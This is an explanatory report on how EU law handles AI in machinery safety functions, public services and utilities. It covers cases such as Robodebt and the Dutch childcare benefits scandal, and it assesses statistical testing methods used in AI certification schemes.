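An official guide is supposed to help, though it won't be binding. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) noted a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions and listed more meetings planned for June and July.

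A person-detector sold separately may need assessment by a notified body for now under either reading. On the narrow reading it belongs in Part B, where the maker can avoid a notified body only if harmonised standards cover all the requirements. At the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), participants worried that existing standards covered the AI requirements only partly. The dispute matters more for a detector built into a robot, which a notified body has to assess on the broad reading but the robot maker assesses alone on the narrow one.

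### The 2026 carve-out

The AI Act originally listed machinery in Section A of Annex I, so the Act's requirements would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machines. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to Section B.

Machine builders had campaigned for this. PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* reports VDMA's argument that the AI Act meant burdensome double regulation, because machine safety law was already strict and covered AI. It also reports that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had called for relief for industrial AI. EU legislators largely agreed, writing in recital 42 of the omnibus that applying both laws "might lead to overlaps".

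The duplication was probably smaller than claimed. Makers would have had to meet two sets of requirements, but one notified body could have checked both in a single procedure. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery had also agreed that a machinery assessor wouldn't need full designation under the AI Act.

In exchange for the move, the Commission must write AI requirements into the machinery regulation. According to the amendments reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, these requirements must reflect the AI Act's core requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028 and give protection consistent with the AI Act. Parliament or the member states' governments can block them within two months, or four if either asks for more time.

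The main fear about the carve-out is that it will leave a gap. The AI requirements start automatically on 2 August 2028 for lifts and other products in Section A, but for machinery they start only if the Commission has written them by then. The legislators evidently saw this risk, because recital 42 gives avoiding "a legal gap" as a reason for the deadline. EUROGIP accepts that the stated aim is to reorganise the duties, not abolish them, but cautions that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

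The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign trained people to oversee it, and requires employers to inform workers before introducing it. The Commission does not have to transfer these duties, so a gap looks likely. General workplace safety law still applies to employers, but it may not cover AI as specifically.

Trade unions had raised a similar concern in an earlier dispute. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), several industry associations asked to delay outside assessment under items 5 and 6 until at least 24 months after the official guide had settled what the items mean. Their strongest point was that safety functions are integral to a machine's design, so a maker that misjudges the scope may have to redesign the machine. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) replied that nobody knew when the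 guide would be ready, and that assessors can qualify without harmonised standards, for example by demonstrating their methods on test models. The omnibus left both items and their start date unchanged.

The old directive applies until 20 January 2027 and has no category for AI. After that date, notified bodies will assess self-evolving safety systems against the machinery regulation's existing requirements. For example, a self-evolving machine must not act outside its defined task and space, and software with a safety function must keep records of its safety decisions for a year. Makers with certificates under the old directive may need a supplementary certificate for the AI.

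For about 18 months, an outside assessor will have to examine these systems without a detailed list of AI requirements. The assessor can ask whether the training images included people crouching or using wheelchairs, but the law won't explicitly require the maker to show it. Once the new requirements apply, makers can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards until machinery has its own. So far, the only AI Act standard they can use is the one on quality management.

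### Safety levels and failure rates

Engineers rate a machine's safety functions by SIL, as on railways, or by performance level (PL), which runs from a to e. They choose the level based on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. If a worker often enters the danger area and could lose a hand, but could usually step back in time, the function needs PL d.

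| Performance level | Corresponding SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 years |
| b | 1 | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
| c | 1 | 1 to 3 in a million | 38 years |
| d | 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 years |
| e | 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 years |

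The last column assumes continuous operation. The rates describe random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. A misread image is more like a design error. The standards try to prevent design errors through rules on how engineers specify, write and test software, but those rules are poorly suited to software trained on data.

A technical report from 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, was the first to provide a basis for using AI in functional safety, according to IBF Solutions. It distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that only helps engineers develop one, and from AI that affects safety indirectly or not at all. It also sorts AI technology into three classes:

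- Class I: engineers can apply the existing safety standards, as they perhaps could for a very small decision tree.
- Class II: the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that supply the missing evidence.
- Class III: nobody has yet identified suitable methods.

A deep network that recognises people is at best in class II. The report allows such a network in a safety function if engineers supply the extra evidence, and it describes using conventional components to supervise AI. But it is only advice, so an assessor can't certify a product against it. Its successor, the specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the advice into requirements.

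### A person-detector backed by a laser scanner

Suppose a factory runs a robot arm without a fence, and a laser scanner near the floor monitors the area around it. Safety engineers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If the arm takes half a second to stop after someone enters the scanner's zone, that person gets 0.8 metres closer. The engineers add 1.2 metres because people can reach forward beyond their feet. The scanner therefore has to stop the arm when anything comes within 2 metres.

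The scanner stops the arm when anything crosses the 2-metre line, whether a worker or a trolley, and every stop interrupts production. So the engineers add a camera with a neural network that recognises people 4 metres away and slows the arm, which can then often finish its movement before anyone reaches the line. If the network misses someone, the scanner still stops the arm. This protects the person only if the engineers calculated the 2 metres for an arm at full speed, because the network won't have slowed it.

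In this design, the scanner provides PL d. No safety function depends on the network, so it needs no performance level and probably wouldn't need assessment by a notified body. The network could miss one person in 100 without making the cell less safe than with the scanner alone.

Suppose the managers want the network to override the scanner whenever it detects a trolley. If people enter the 2-metre zone ten times an hour and the network mistakes one person in 1,000 for a trolley, it will fail dangerously about once every 100 hours. That rate is 10,000 times the limit for PL d. To meet the limit, the network could mistake no more than one person in 10 million, and demonstrating that would take about 30 million independent test approaches without an error. The network would also be part of a safety function, so item 5 or 6 would apply if a frozen model counts as self-evolving.

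Even in the first design, the scanner protects people only where it can detect them. A beam at ankle height won't detect a worker who leans in over a workbench. If the camera is the only device watching that side, only the AI is protecting the worker. Adding a fence panel would probably be cheaper than proving that the network is reliable enough.

### Robot accidents

Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found 41 robot-related workplace deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. In 78% of cases the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, often during maintenance. The total averages fewer than two deaths a year, out of roughly 5,000 annual workplace deaths in the country.

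Nathan Sanders and colleagues (2024) studied the severe injury reports that American employers have to file. They found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022, which caused 93 injuries. Stationary robots were involved in 54 accidents, which mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mostly caused fractures to the legs and feet.

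Neither study shows that AI was a cause. The records describe how the robot injured the worker but rarely what kind of software controlled it, and many of the robots were probably repeating programmed movements. The pattern of deaths is a stronger argument for better ways to cut the power before maintenance than for certifying AI.

In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea crushed a man to death while he was checking its sensor. News reports said the robot had failed to distinguish him from a box of peppers. That would be a failure of perception, but the reports don't establish that the robot used machine learning.

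These counts also don't measure the risk of working near a robot, because nobody recorded how many hours people spent near one. Robots can prevent injuries too, by taking over dangerous jobs. Rania Gihleb and colleagues (2022) estimated that American areas with substantially more robots (one standard deviation) had about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers a year.

European data are no better yet. Every five years, member states must send the European Commission accident data that it can use to revise Annex I. Nine had not done so by November 2025, four months after the first deadline, according to CECE's *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting*. The contractor analysing the data told the Commission's expert group in April 2026 that national figures were inconsistent and lacked detail. Others in the group wanted the study to establish whether the machine was at fault in each accident.

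### Recorded harm or inherited law?

The regulation places learned safety systems in Part A, where products need a notified body, but leaves out industrial robots, even though robots have caused more recorded harm and learned safety systems were still rare in 2025. Its criteria for future additions suggest why. The Commission can add a product to Part A without any record of accidents if the potential risk is serious and either suitable standards are missing or the methods for assessing the risk of a new technology are uncertain. A learned person-detector meets both conditions.

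Legislators therefore seem to have acted on expected danger rather than recorded injuries. That explains why they chose AI with a safety function, but existing machinery law better explains why factories come so early. Notified bodies were already assessing presses and saws under the 2006 directive, so the EU only had to add two entries to an existing list. As a result, the duty to use a notified body starts more than ten months before the AI Act's first rules for high-risk systems. This duty may affect few products at first, because most factory AI only raises output and engineers can often use a conventional scanner to protect people.

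## Public services and utilities: case studies of harm

The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI grouped parts of the public sector with healthcare and transport as high-risk. The harms from AI in public services, such as a stopped allowance, a refused visa or a wrongful arrest, are mostly to rights and income rather than physical safety. They can still be severe, because one faulty rule can affect every benefit claimant in a country, and many claimants have no savings to live on while they appeal.

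### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to look for overpaid benefits. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights under review, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the figures differed and the person didn't explain why, the government demanded money.

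Suppose a shop worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would average the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and wrongly count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each fortnight on benefits. The method is reliable only for people with steady wages, which many people on benefits don't have.

Robodebt used no machine learning and probably wouldn't count as AI under the EU's AI Act, whose preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A duty to certify AI would therefore not have covered one of the worst known failures of automated public services.

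The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under its Robodebt scheme and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The judge noted many documented deaths connected to the debts. In 2023, a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that the scheme's income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

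Compensation has been slow. In 2021 the court approved a A$112 million settlement and saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then uncovered more such evidence, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost above A$2.4 billion, which seems to include the cancelled debts. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments based on individual assessments should start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

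An assessor could have found the fault before launch by checking the payslips of 20 casual workers. But the government continued the scheme even after it received legal advice and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging, so someone with the power to stop the scheme would have helped more than another report.

In a later, smaller failure, Australia's government wrongly cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers between 2022 and 2024, according to an August 2025 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The software, like that in the earlier case, followed fixed rules, and it had not been updated when the law changed to require officials to consider each person's circumstances before cancelling payments.

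### The Dutch cases

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved machine learning. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the tax authority ran a risk classification model every month from April 2013 to November 2019. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators. It gave each application a risk score, which determined which applications officials checked by hand.

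The model's indicators included whether the applicant was Dutch and how old the applicant's citizen service number was. An adult with a new number has usually moved to the country recently, and the finance ministry also discusses the number's age as a use of nationality (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022). Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls such an indicator a proxy, a seemingly neutral feature that correlates with a protected characteristic. The model also gave higher scores to people on low incomes, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021).

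Amnesty International found that the model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often, and that the officials who reviewed flagged applications lacked information about them. Training the model on the results of these reviews could make the bias worse. If officials check more foreign applicants, they find more of those applicants' mistakes, and the model may then treat being foreign as a stronger sign of error.

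About 69,500 parents applied for compensation, according to a progress report on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications site. The authorities had assessed the applications by the end of 2025, and recognised victims had received €40,400 on average, according to a later letter on the same site. These figures don't measure the harm the model did, because some applicants weren't victims and the model hadn't selected every victim. Officials also ran fraud investigations without the model, and often demanded a whole year's allowance back over a small mistake. Certifying the model could have removed the nationality indicator but would not have changed that practice.

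The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful uses of nationality data, including in the model. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the government had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

Another Dutch system, SyRI, combined records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life. According to JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), the government had not shown the court the risk models, indicators or data. The court warned that SyRI might discriminate against poor people or migrants. The government denied that the software taught itself, but the court couldn't check this, so it is unclear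 whether SyRI used machine learning. The court also didn't count how many people were harmed.

The scandal had led to few changes by the time the data protection authority reviewed 2023 in its annual report, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In November 2024 the authority found that the student finance agency had also used a discriminatory algorithm, to look for misuse of grants for students living away from home. The algorithm was a simple scoring rule, and DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports that its criteria included type of education.

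### Policing, migration and emergency calls

In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after face-recognition software matched his driving licence photo to blurry security footage. He spent about 30 hours in custody. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest people based only on such a match. The wrong match came from machine-learning software, but the police also failed to investigate properly before arresting him.

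The Court of Appeal in London dealt more directly with testing when it ruled against South Wales Police in August 2020. The force had scanned faces in crowds without checking, itself or through an independent body, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept the details of its training data confidential. The court did not find that the software was biased. The ruling is good evidence for outside assessment because an assessor with a legal right to see the data could have checked what the police couldn't. The AI Act provides for an outside check of police biometrics in some circumstances, but not of software that predicts who will commit a crime.

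Britain's Home Office relied on voice-recognition software, which at the time generally used machine learning, to find visa holders who had sent someone else to speak for them in English tests. The testing company classed 97% of about 58,000 tests as suspicious, including about 34,000 that it considered definitely invalid, and the Home Office cancelled visas on that basis. The National Audit Office reported in 2019 that the Home Office had lacked the expertise to validate the results and had not sought an expert opinion when it began acting on them. Cheating was widespread, but about 3,600 people had won appeals by then, some on human rights grounds rather than by proving their innocence. The number of people wrongly accused is still unknown.

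The best-known failure in emergency dispatch involved only conventional software. In October 1992 the London Ambulance Service's new system lost track of its vehicles, and some patients waited hours. Newspapers reported 20 to 30 deaths, but the official inquiry noted that no coroner had blamed a death on a late ambulance. The inquiry found that the software was incomplete and not fully tested.

In a Copenhagen trial, a model listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues reported in 2021 that dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cases with the alerts (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without them (90.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. An accurate model may therefore add little when dispatchers are already good, and testing the software alone wouldn't show this.

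| Case | Machine learning? | Could a check before use have found the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No | Yes, with a few irregular earners' payslips |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Yes | Yes for the nationality indicator, no for the harsh repayment demands |
| SyRI | Unclear | Only if the assessor could see the model |
| Detroit arrest | Yes | It could have measured false matches, but not prevented poor police work |
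| English tests | Almost certainly | It could have measured how often the software wrongly accused people |
| London ambulances | No | Yes, with a realistic test at full load |

The answers in the last column benefit from hindsight. These cases are well known because they went wrong, and nobody has a comparable list of public systems that worked. The cases therefore can't show how often public systems cause harm, or whether machine-learning systems are more harmful than simple rules.

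### Water, gas, electricity and traffic lights

The AI Act also lets providers assess their own AI safety components for supplying water, gas, heating and electricity, or for managing road traffic. Failures in these systems can cause physical harm. Software that controls chlorine levels at a waterworks, for example, could add too little to kill bacteria or enough to make people ill. As in factories, engineers can limit the danger with conventional equipment, such as a separate sensor that stops the pump. Traffic signals commonly have a monitor that overrides the software and switches them to a safe mode if two conflicting directions get a green light.

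In September 2018, workers in Massachusetts replaced a gas main but left the pressure sensors connected to the old pipe. As pressure in the old pipe fell, the control valves opened and sent high-pressure gas into people's homes. One person died, 22 went to hospital, and fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings. The valves did not use AI, but an AI controller that relied on the same sensors could have failed in the same way. An assessor who tested only the software would have missed the fault, because the software would have responded correctly to the readings it received.

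No major inquiry seems to have blamed machine learning for deaths or injuries in these networks. It is therefore classed as high-risk because of the danger expected from it, as are learned safety systems in machinery.

The level of danger doesn't determine who assesses an AI system, however. A notified body may have to assess the AI that controls the flame in a home gas boiler, while the provider alone assesses the AI that controls gas pressure for a whole city, probably because EU product law already had assessors for boilers. Energy and water regulators provide some outside control by supervising the companies that run the networks, but the AI Act doesn't require these regulators to approve the software before it is used.

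### Four duties in place of a certificate

For most public-service AI, the act relies on the provider's self-assessment, registration, an impact assessment by the public body that uses the system, and supervision afterwards. A tax authority that builds its own model is both provider and user, so it may carry out both assessments.

Providers and public bodies have to register high-risk systems in an EU database. The public can look up a benefits system there, but the entries for policing, migration and border control are in a restricted section. Utility systems go into national registers.

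Before first use, a public body must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. A body using software to score benefit claims would describe who could be affected and how, who will oversee the scores, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the act, but doesn't need that authority's approval. Utilities don't have to do this assessment for safety components.

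The European Union's Digital Omnibus changed several of these rules. A public body can now reuse relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment that privacy law requires. Equality bodies and other rights authorities can get a system's documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay.

The omnibus also affects tests for discrimination. Checking whether software flags an ethnic minority more often requires knowing which claimants belong to it, and privacy law restricts such data. The omnibus lets users of high-risk AI, as well as providers, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if nothing else would work, but it doesn't require users to look for bias.

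### The case for self-assessment

There would be few competent assessors for this work at first, and the omnibus doesn't yet let notified bodies seek designation for benefits software.

Assessors would also need an agreed measure of fairness. Suppose software flags 80% of claims that contain errors and 10% of correct claims, in two groups of 1,000 claimants each. In the first group, 100 claims contain errors, so it flags 80 of those and 90 correct ones. In the second, 200 claims contain errors, so it flags 160 of those and 80 correct ones. The software treats both groups alike in that its error rates are the same, but 53% of the people it flags in the first group had made no error, compared with 33% in the second. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that an imperfect system can't equalise all these rates if the groups differ in how often they make errors.

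The city of Amsterdam ran into this difficulty when it tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* described the project in June 2025. An early version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. The developers adjusted the training data, but in a live trial the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and the city abandoned it. Of the cases here, this one best supports self-assessment, because the city tested its own system, found the fault and stopped without an outside assessor.

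Supporters can also argue that public bodies already answer to courts, ombudsmen and auditors more than most private companies do. A court can decide whether a debt is lawful, a question a technical assessor may not be qualified to judge.

### The case against

In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that Britain's welfare department had found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in the machine-learning system it used to vet requests for benefit advances. Unlike Amsterdam, the department kept using its system, arguing that staff made the final decisions. That may have been reasonable, but the department wanted the savings and also decided whether the disparities were acceptable.

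The Dutch childcare model shows how impact assessments can fail. Managers shut it down permanently in July 2020 because it did not comply with EU privacy law, and its data protection assessment had not described the privacy risks adequately. They adopted the final assessment in March 2021, according to a government letter on Officiële bekendmakingen, more than a year after the model went out of use.

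Courts and ombudsmen usually act only after someone complains, and people can't easily complain about a risk score they have never seen. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued even after people complained and tribunals ruled in their favour. The Royal Commission's preface, reproduced in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), names the ombudsman, the privacy office and the tribunal among the institutions that failed to hinder it.

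Public auditors can examine systems without waiting for a complaint, and their findings are mixed. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that three met all its basic requirements. The other six had faults such as weak control over performance, possible bias or poor protection against unauthorised access. In 2024 it counted 433 AI systems that government organisations were using or trying out. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use, and only 5% of the 433 were in the public algorithm register. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that 13 of 14 federal agencies whose staff used outside face-recognition systems didn't track which ones they used.

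These audits are a better guide than the scandals to how common poor controls are, because the auditors didn't start from known victims. But the nine Dutch algorithms weren't a random sample, and a missing risk assessment doesn't mean that anyone came to harm. Auditors can usually only recommend changes. A public body will also struggle to assess a model it doesn't understand. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) summarises a white paper by European audit institutions that lists relying too heavily on outside experts among the risks of machine learning in government.

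The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider opening its rules and algorithms to independent experts and giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It didn't propose certification. These measures would cover simple calculations as well as AI, which seems right given how much harm Robodebt did without machine learning. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

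An auditor of this kind could have exposed Robodebt's income averaging early, but exposure alone might not have stopped it, since the government ignored its own tribunals. A compulsory check before launch would have helped only if the assessor had been independent of the ministers who wanted the savings and able to block the launch.

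## Trial audits, missing standards and the supply of assessors

The power to block a faulty AI system is useful only if assessors can find the fault. Certifiers started with systems whose failures would do little damage, but EU law requires outside assessment mostly for products that could injure someone.

### Low-risk systems first

TÜV AUSTRIA's 2021 catalogue sorts AI systems into four levels of criticality, according to the worst that a failure could do.

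| Level | Possible effects of a failure | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No injuries, no loss of confidential data, no ethical or privacy concerns | Basic competence |
| 2 | Limited, temporary injury, or a short interruption of non-critical services | Industry standards and current best practice |
| 3 | Death or lifelong disability, severe financial damage, or attackers taking control | Safety and security measures beyond usual practice |
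| 4 | Many deaths, permanent environmental damage, or the ruin of the organisation | The same, plus formal validation of every component |

One serious consequence of any kind is enough to raise the level. If attackers could manipulate a payroll program and cause severe financial damage, the program would be at level 3 even though it couldn't hurt anyone physically.

Winter and colleagues limited the catalogue to levels 1 and 2 because the higher levels needed more research and field experience, and because they expected low-risk systems to be more common in industry. Their method also assumed that the data a system receives in use would continue to resemble its training data, which is often untrue in driving.

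They also excluded software that learns by trial and error, using the game of Go to explain why. Nobody knows the best move in most positions, so an assessor can't mark a program's moves right or wrong, and a rule against moves that look silly might forbid the winning one.

It makes sense for certifiers to start with low-risk systems, because a mistake in a new audit method does little harm if the audited system is harmless. EASA similarly said it would at first accept machine learning in aircraft only up to level C. But this approach meant that certificates first became available where people needed them least. The law may require outside checks first for the most dangerous uses, which may also be the last that anyone learns how to check.

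As written, level 4 seems to exclude most machine learning, and more experience may not change that. The level requires formal validation of every component, yet the same white paper states that nobody can prove mathematically that a learned model is correct.

### What changed by 2025

In 2025 Schweighofer and colleagues presented the second edition of the catalogue. It gives more attention to unfamiliar inputs, deliberate attacks, fairness, and whether a system can detect when its own answer is unreliable. Performance requirements must be based on a risk assessment of the particular application. The catalogue leaves general-purpose models without a specific intended use, and certified models that customers later adapt, for future work.

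The scheme is still not accredited, and its certificate confirms only that a system meets the requirements in TÜV AUSTRIA's own catalogue. The certificate doesn't replace the assessment by a notified body that the AI Act requires. If the X-ray company obtained one, it would still need a notified body's certificate before it could sell its software in the EU.

By then TÜV AUSTRIA had audited several AI systems in production, and the white paper lists typical mistakes from its audits:

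- Developers trained and tested a system on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, although customers would use it all over Europe.
- They put images from the same video into both the training set and the test set.
- They imitated difficult operating conditions with image filters instead of collecting real images.
- They used a test set too small to support any confident conclusion.
- They used machine learning for a task that a few simple rules could have handled.

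An outsider could find most of these by asking where the data came from and how the developers divided them. Even experts can easily make such mistakes, as a well-known study of pneumonia detection shows. The researchers divided 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at random, so many patients had X-rays in both the training set and the validation set. The model could therefore recognise the patient instead of the disease. When the researchers later kept each patient's images in the same set, the model did worse.

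The white paper doesn't report how often each mistake occurred, and TÜV AUSTRIA earns money from audits. The list is therefore weak evidence of how common bad testing is, though it is better evidence that an audit can find such mistakes before customers do.

### A domain, a pass mark and a random sample

*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* defines a system's functional trustworthiness by a test on independent random samples from a precisely described application domain, with a pass mark that reflects the risk. The description must specify how to draw the samples, because the same software can score very differently on different samples. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of software that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. If it judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly, it will be about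 80% accurate on a random sample from production, but only 50% accurate on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. Both figures are correct for their samples, but the first would badly mislead a factory that makes mostly red parts.

People will interpret the text of a domain definition differently. For example, they may disagree about whether a "standing chest X-ray" includes one of a patient held upright by two nurses. Schweighofer and colleagues propose settling such cases by asking how an average informed user would understand the text, an idea they compare with product liability law. This is reasonable, but it makes a statistical test depend partly on a legal judgement.

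The pass mark has to leave room for luck. Suppose a system must be more than 90% accurate and gets 94% of the test cases right:

| Test cases | Correct | Chance of doing at least this well with a true accuracy of 90% | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 11.7% | Not enough evidence |
| 200 | 188 | 3.2% | Pass |

The same score therefore fails on 100 cases and passes on 200. The test can also fail a system that is good enough. A system with a true accuracy of 94% will get fewer than 188 of 200 cases right, and so fail, about four times in ten. Larger samples reduce that risk but cost more.

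An assessor can save some effort by sampling rare cases more heavily. If 5% of tumours are smaller than a centimetre, a random sample of 400 ill patients will include about 20 with tumours that small. The assessor could deliberately include 200 such patients and give each one less weight in the overall result. The 2023 paper allows this if precise mathematical arguments support it for the system being assessed.

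In TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme, the business case, legal duties and a risk analysis determine how good the system has to be, so the developer has a lot of influence over the pass mark. A company could choose a low one and reach it honestly. The auditors are supposed to check whether the requirements make sense, but that check depends on their judgement and on how willing they are to argue with a paying customer.

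### Testing a model again after an update

An updated model needs a new test, but repeating the test after every update raises the chance that a model below the pass mark will eventually pass by luck. Suppose a company retrains a model ten times, and every version is slightly below the pass mark and has up to a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

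The assessor could divide the 5% equally among a fixed number of tests, but nobody knows in advance how many updates there will be, and dividing it too finely makes every test very hard to pass. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest two alternatives:

- **Fixed-sequence testing:** the assessor tests every version at the full 5% level, but the sequence ends at the first failure. This keeps the overall risk at 5%, but one bad update ends the whole procedure.
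- **The fallback procedure:** the assessor gives each planned version a share of the 5%, and a version that passes hands its allowance on to the next. With five planned versions, the first has to pass at the 1% level. If it does, the second has to pass at 2%. If the second fails, its allowance is lost and the third starts again at 1%.

An unchanged model can also get worse because its surroundings change. Checking its accuracy in service requires correct answers, which for a tumour detector may mean waiting for biopsies. The white paper therefore proposes watching the inputs. Let *p* be the original distribution of inputs, *q* the new one, and *d*(*p*, *q*) the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any group of inputs. If the correct answer for each input stays the same, then:

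|error under *p* − error under *q*| ≤ *d*(*p*, *q*)

If a tenth of the images start coming from a completely new type of scanner, the error rate can rise by at most 10 percentage points, and it may not rise at all if the software reads the new images as well as the old ones. The distance between two large sets of images is also hard to measure, so an alarm should prompt a check of the software's accuracy on new labelled cases.

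### The Swiss scheme

Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the certification company CertX have developed another scheme, certAInty. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe how the team turned 38 laws, standards and guidance documents into 139 objectives, with 260 ways of showing compliance. Sixty-two of the objectives concern human oversight and only two concern safety itself, although the 36 on reliability cover many of the same issues. The team had yet to add objectives for fairness and data privacy.

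The team behind the Swiss scheme evaluated 95 technical methods and tested its procedures on software that classifies skin lesions and software that detects vehicles on construction sites. Both are high-risk uses, whereas TÜV AUSTRIA had restricted itself to harmless systems. But the industrial partners wanted to remain anonymous, and the detailed example that Denzel et al. published is unrelated to their systems.

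That example uses a public collection of 25,331 skin images. The researchers trained a network on it, then simulated camera noise and changes in brightness 1,000 times for each test image.

| Simulated disturbance | Mean accuracy | 95% interval | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker brightness change | 72.6% | ±7 points | 9 points |
| Stronger brightness change | 71.1% | ±15 points | 14 points |
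| Weaker noise | 71.3% | ±13 points | 10 points |
| Stronger noise | 69.7% | ±21 points | 16 points |
| Both, weaker | 69.1% | ±29 points | 18 points |
| Both, stronger | 67.5% | ±35 points | 21 points |

Average accuracy falls by only about five points from the mildest disturbance to the worst, but the results become much less predictable. The intervals must be approximate, because the last one extends above 100%, which is impossible. The network's confidence also becomes less reliable as a sign of whether its output is correct, which matters to a doctor deciding when to overrule it.

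This example has no minimum accuracy, so the system can neither pass nor fail. It shows how to measure a system, but certification also requires someone to decide whether a result such as 67.5% is too low. Simulated noise is a limited substitute for images from a real camera in a badly lit surgery. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors list a similar shortcut, using filters instead of testing under real conditions, among the typical mistakes.

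Forster and colleagues report that fairness has no universally accepted metrics and that large language models are hard to assess because their behaviour depends so much on context. The scheme's software can at least make repeated checks cheaper by automatically rerunning the tests whenever developers change the model or its data.

### An art installation that failed

Autischer and colleagues tried a public catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS on RIOT, an interactive film that uses a webcam to track the viewer's facial expression. A small neural network classifies the expression as angry, afraid, calm or surprised, and the plot changes accordingly.

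The researchers rated the risk as medium in four of the catalogue's six areas and low in the other two, then examined reliability and fairness in detail. They judged that the system could pass on reliability with more testing and better documentation. It failed on fairness because its developers had not defined which groups to compare or how to measure differences between them.

The test case was awkward because the developers had moved on years earlier and the researchers had to assume which version of the network the installation used. A normal applicant would have filled the gaps in the records and tried again, so the failure may be due as much to missing records as to the software.

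The trial is more informative about the catalogue, which was thorough but slow to use and had some nearly identical questions in different places. It concentrated on documents and never required the assessor to examine the code. TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue might have helped with the technical questions, but the company keeps its auditors' instructions confidential, so outsiders can't check whether two of its auditors would reach the same verdict.

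A company selling a system like RIOT in the EU might need a notified body, because emotion recognition counts as biometrics under the AI Act. The researchers saw no more than a medium risk in any area.

### Certifying an emergency brake

In April 2026, Levy and Perl (2026) made a more ambitious proposal in *Bounding the Black Box*. They proposed to separate choosing an acceptable risk from measuring it. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of disturbances, ε, that the system must withstand. The developer would then use statistical software to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, and the system would pass only if that limit was no higher than δ.

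This addresses the weakness in TÜV AUSTRIA's approach, because the developer no longer influences the pass mark. Anyone could repeat the test against the same published numbers without access to the model's internals.

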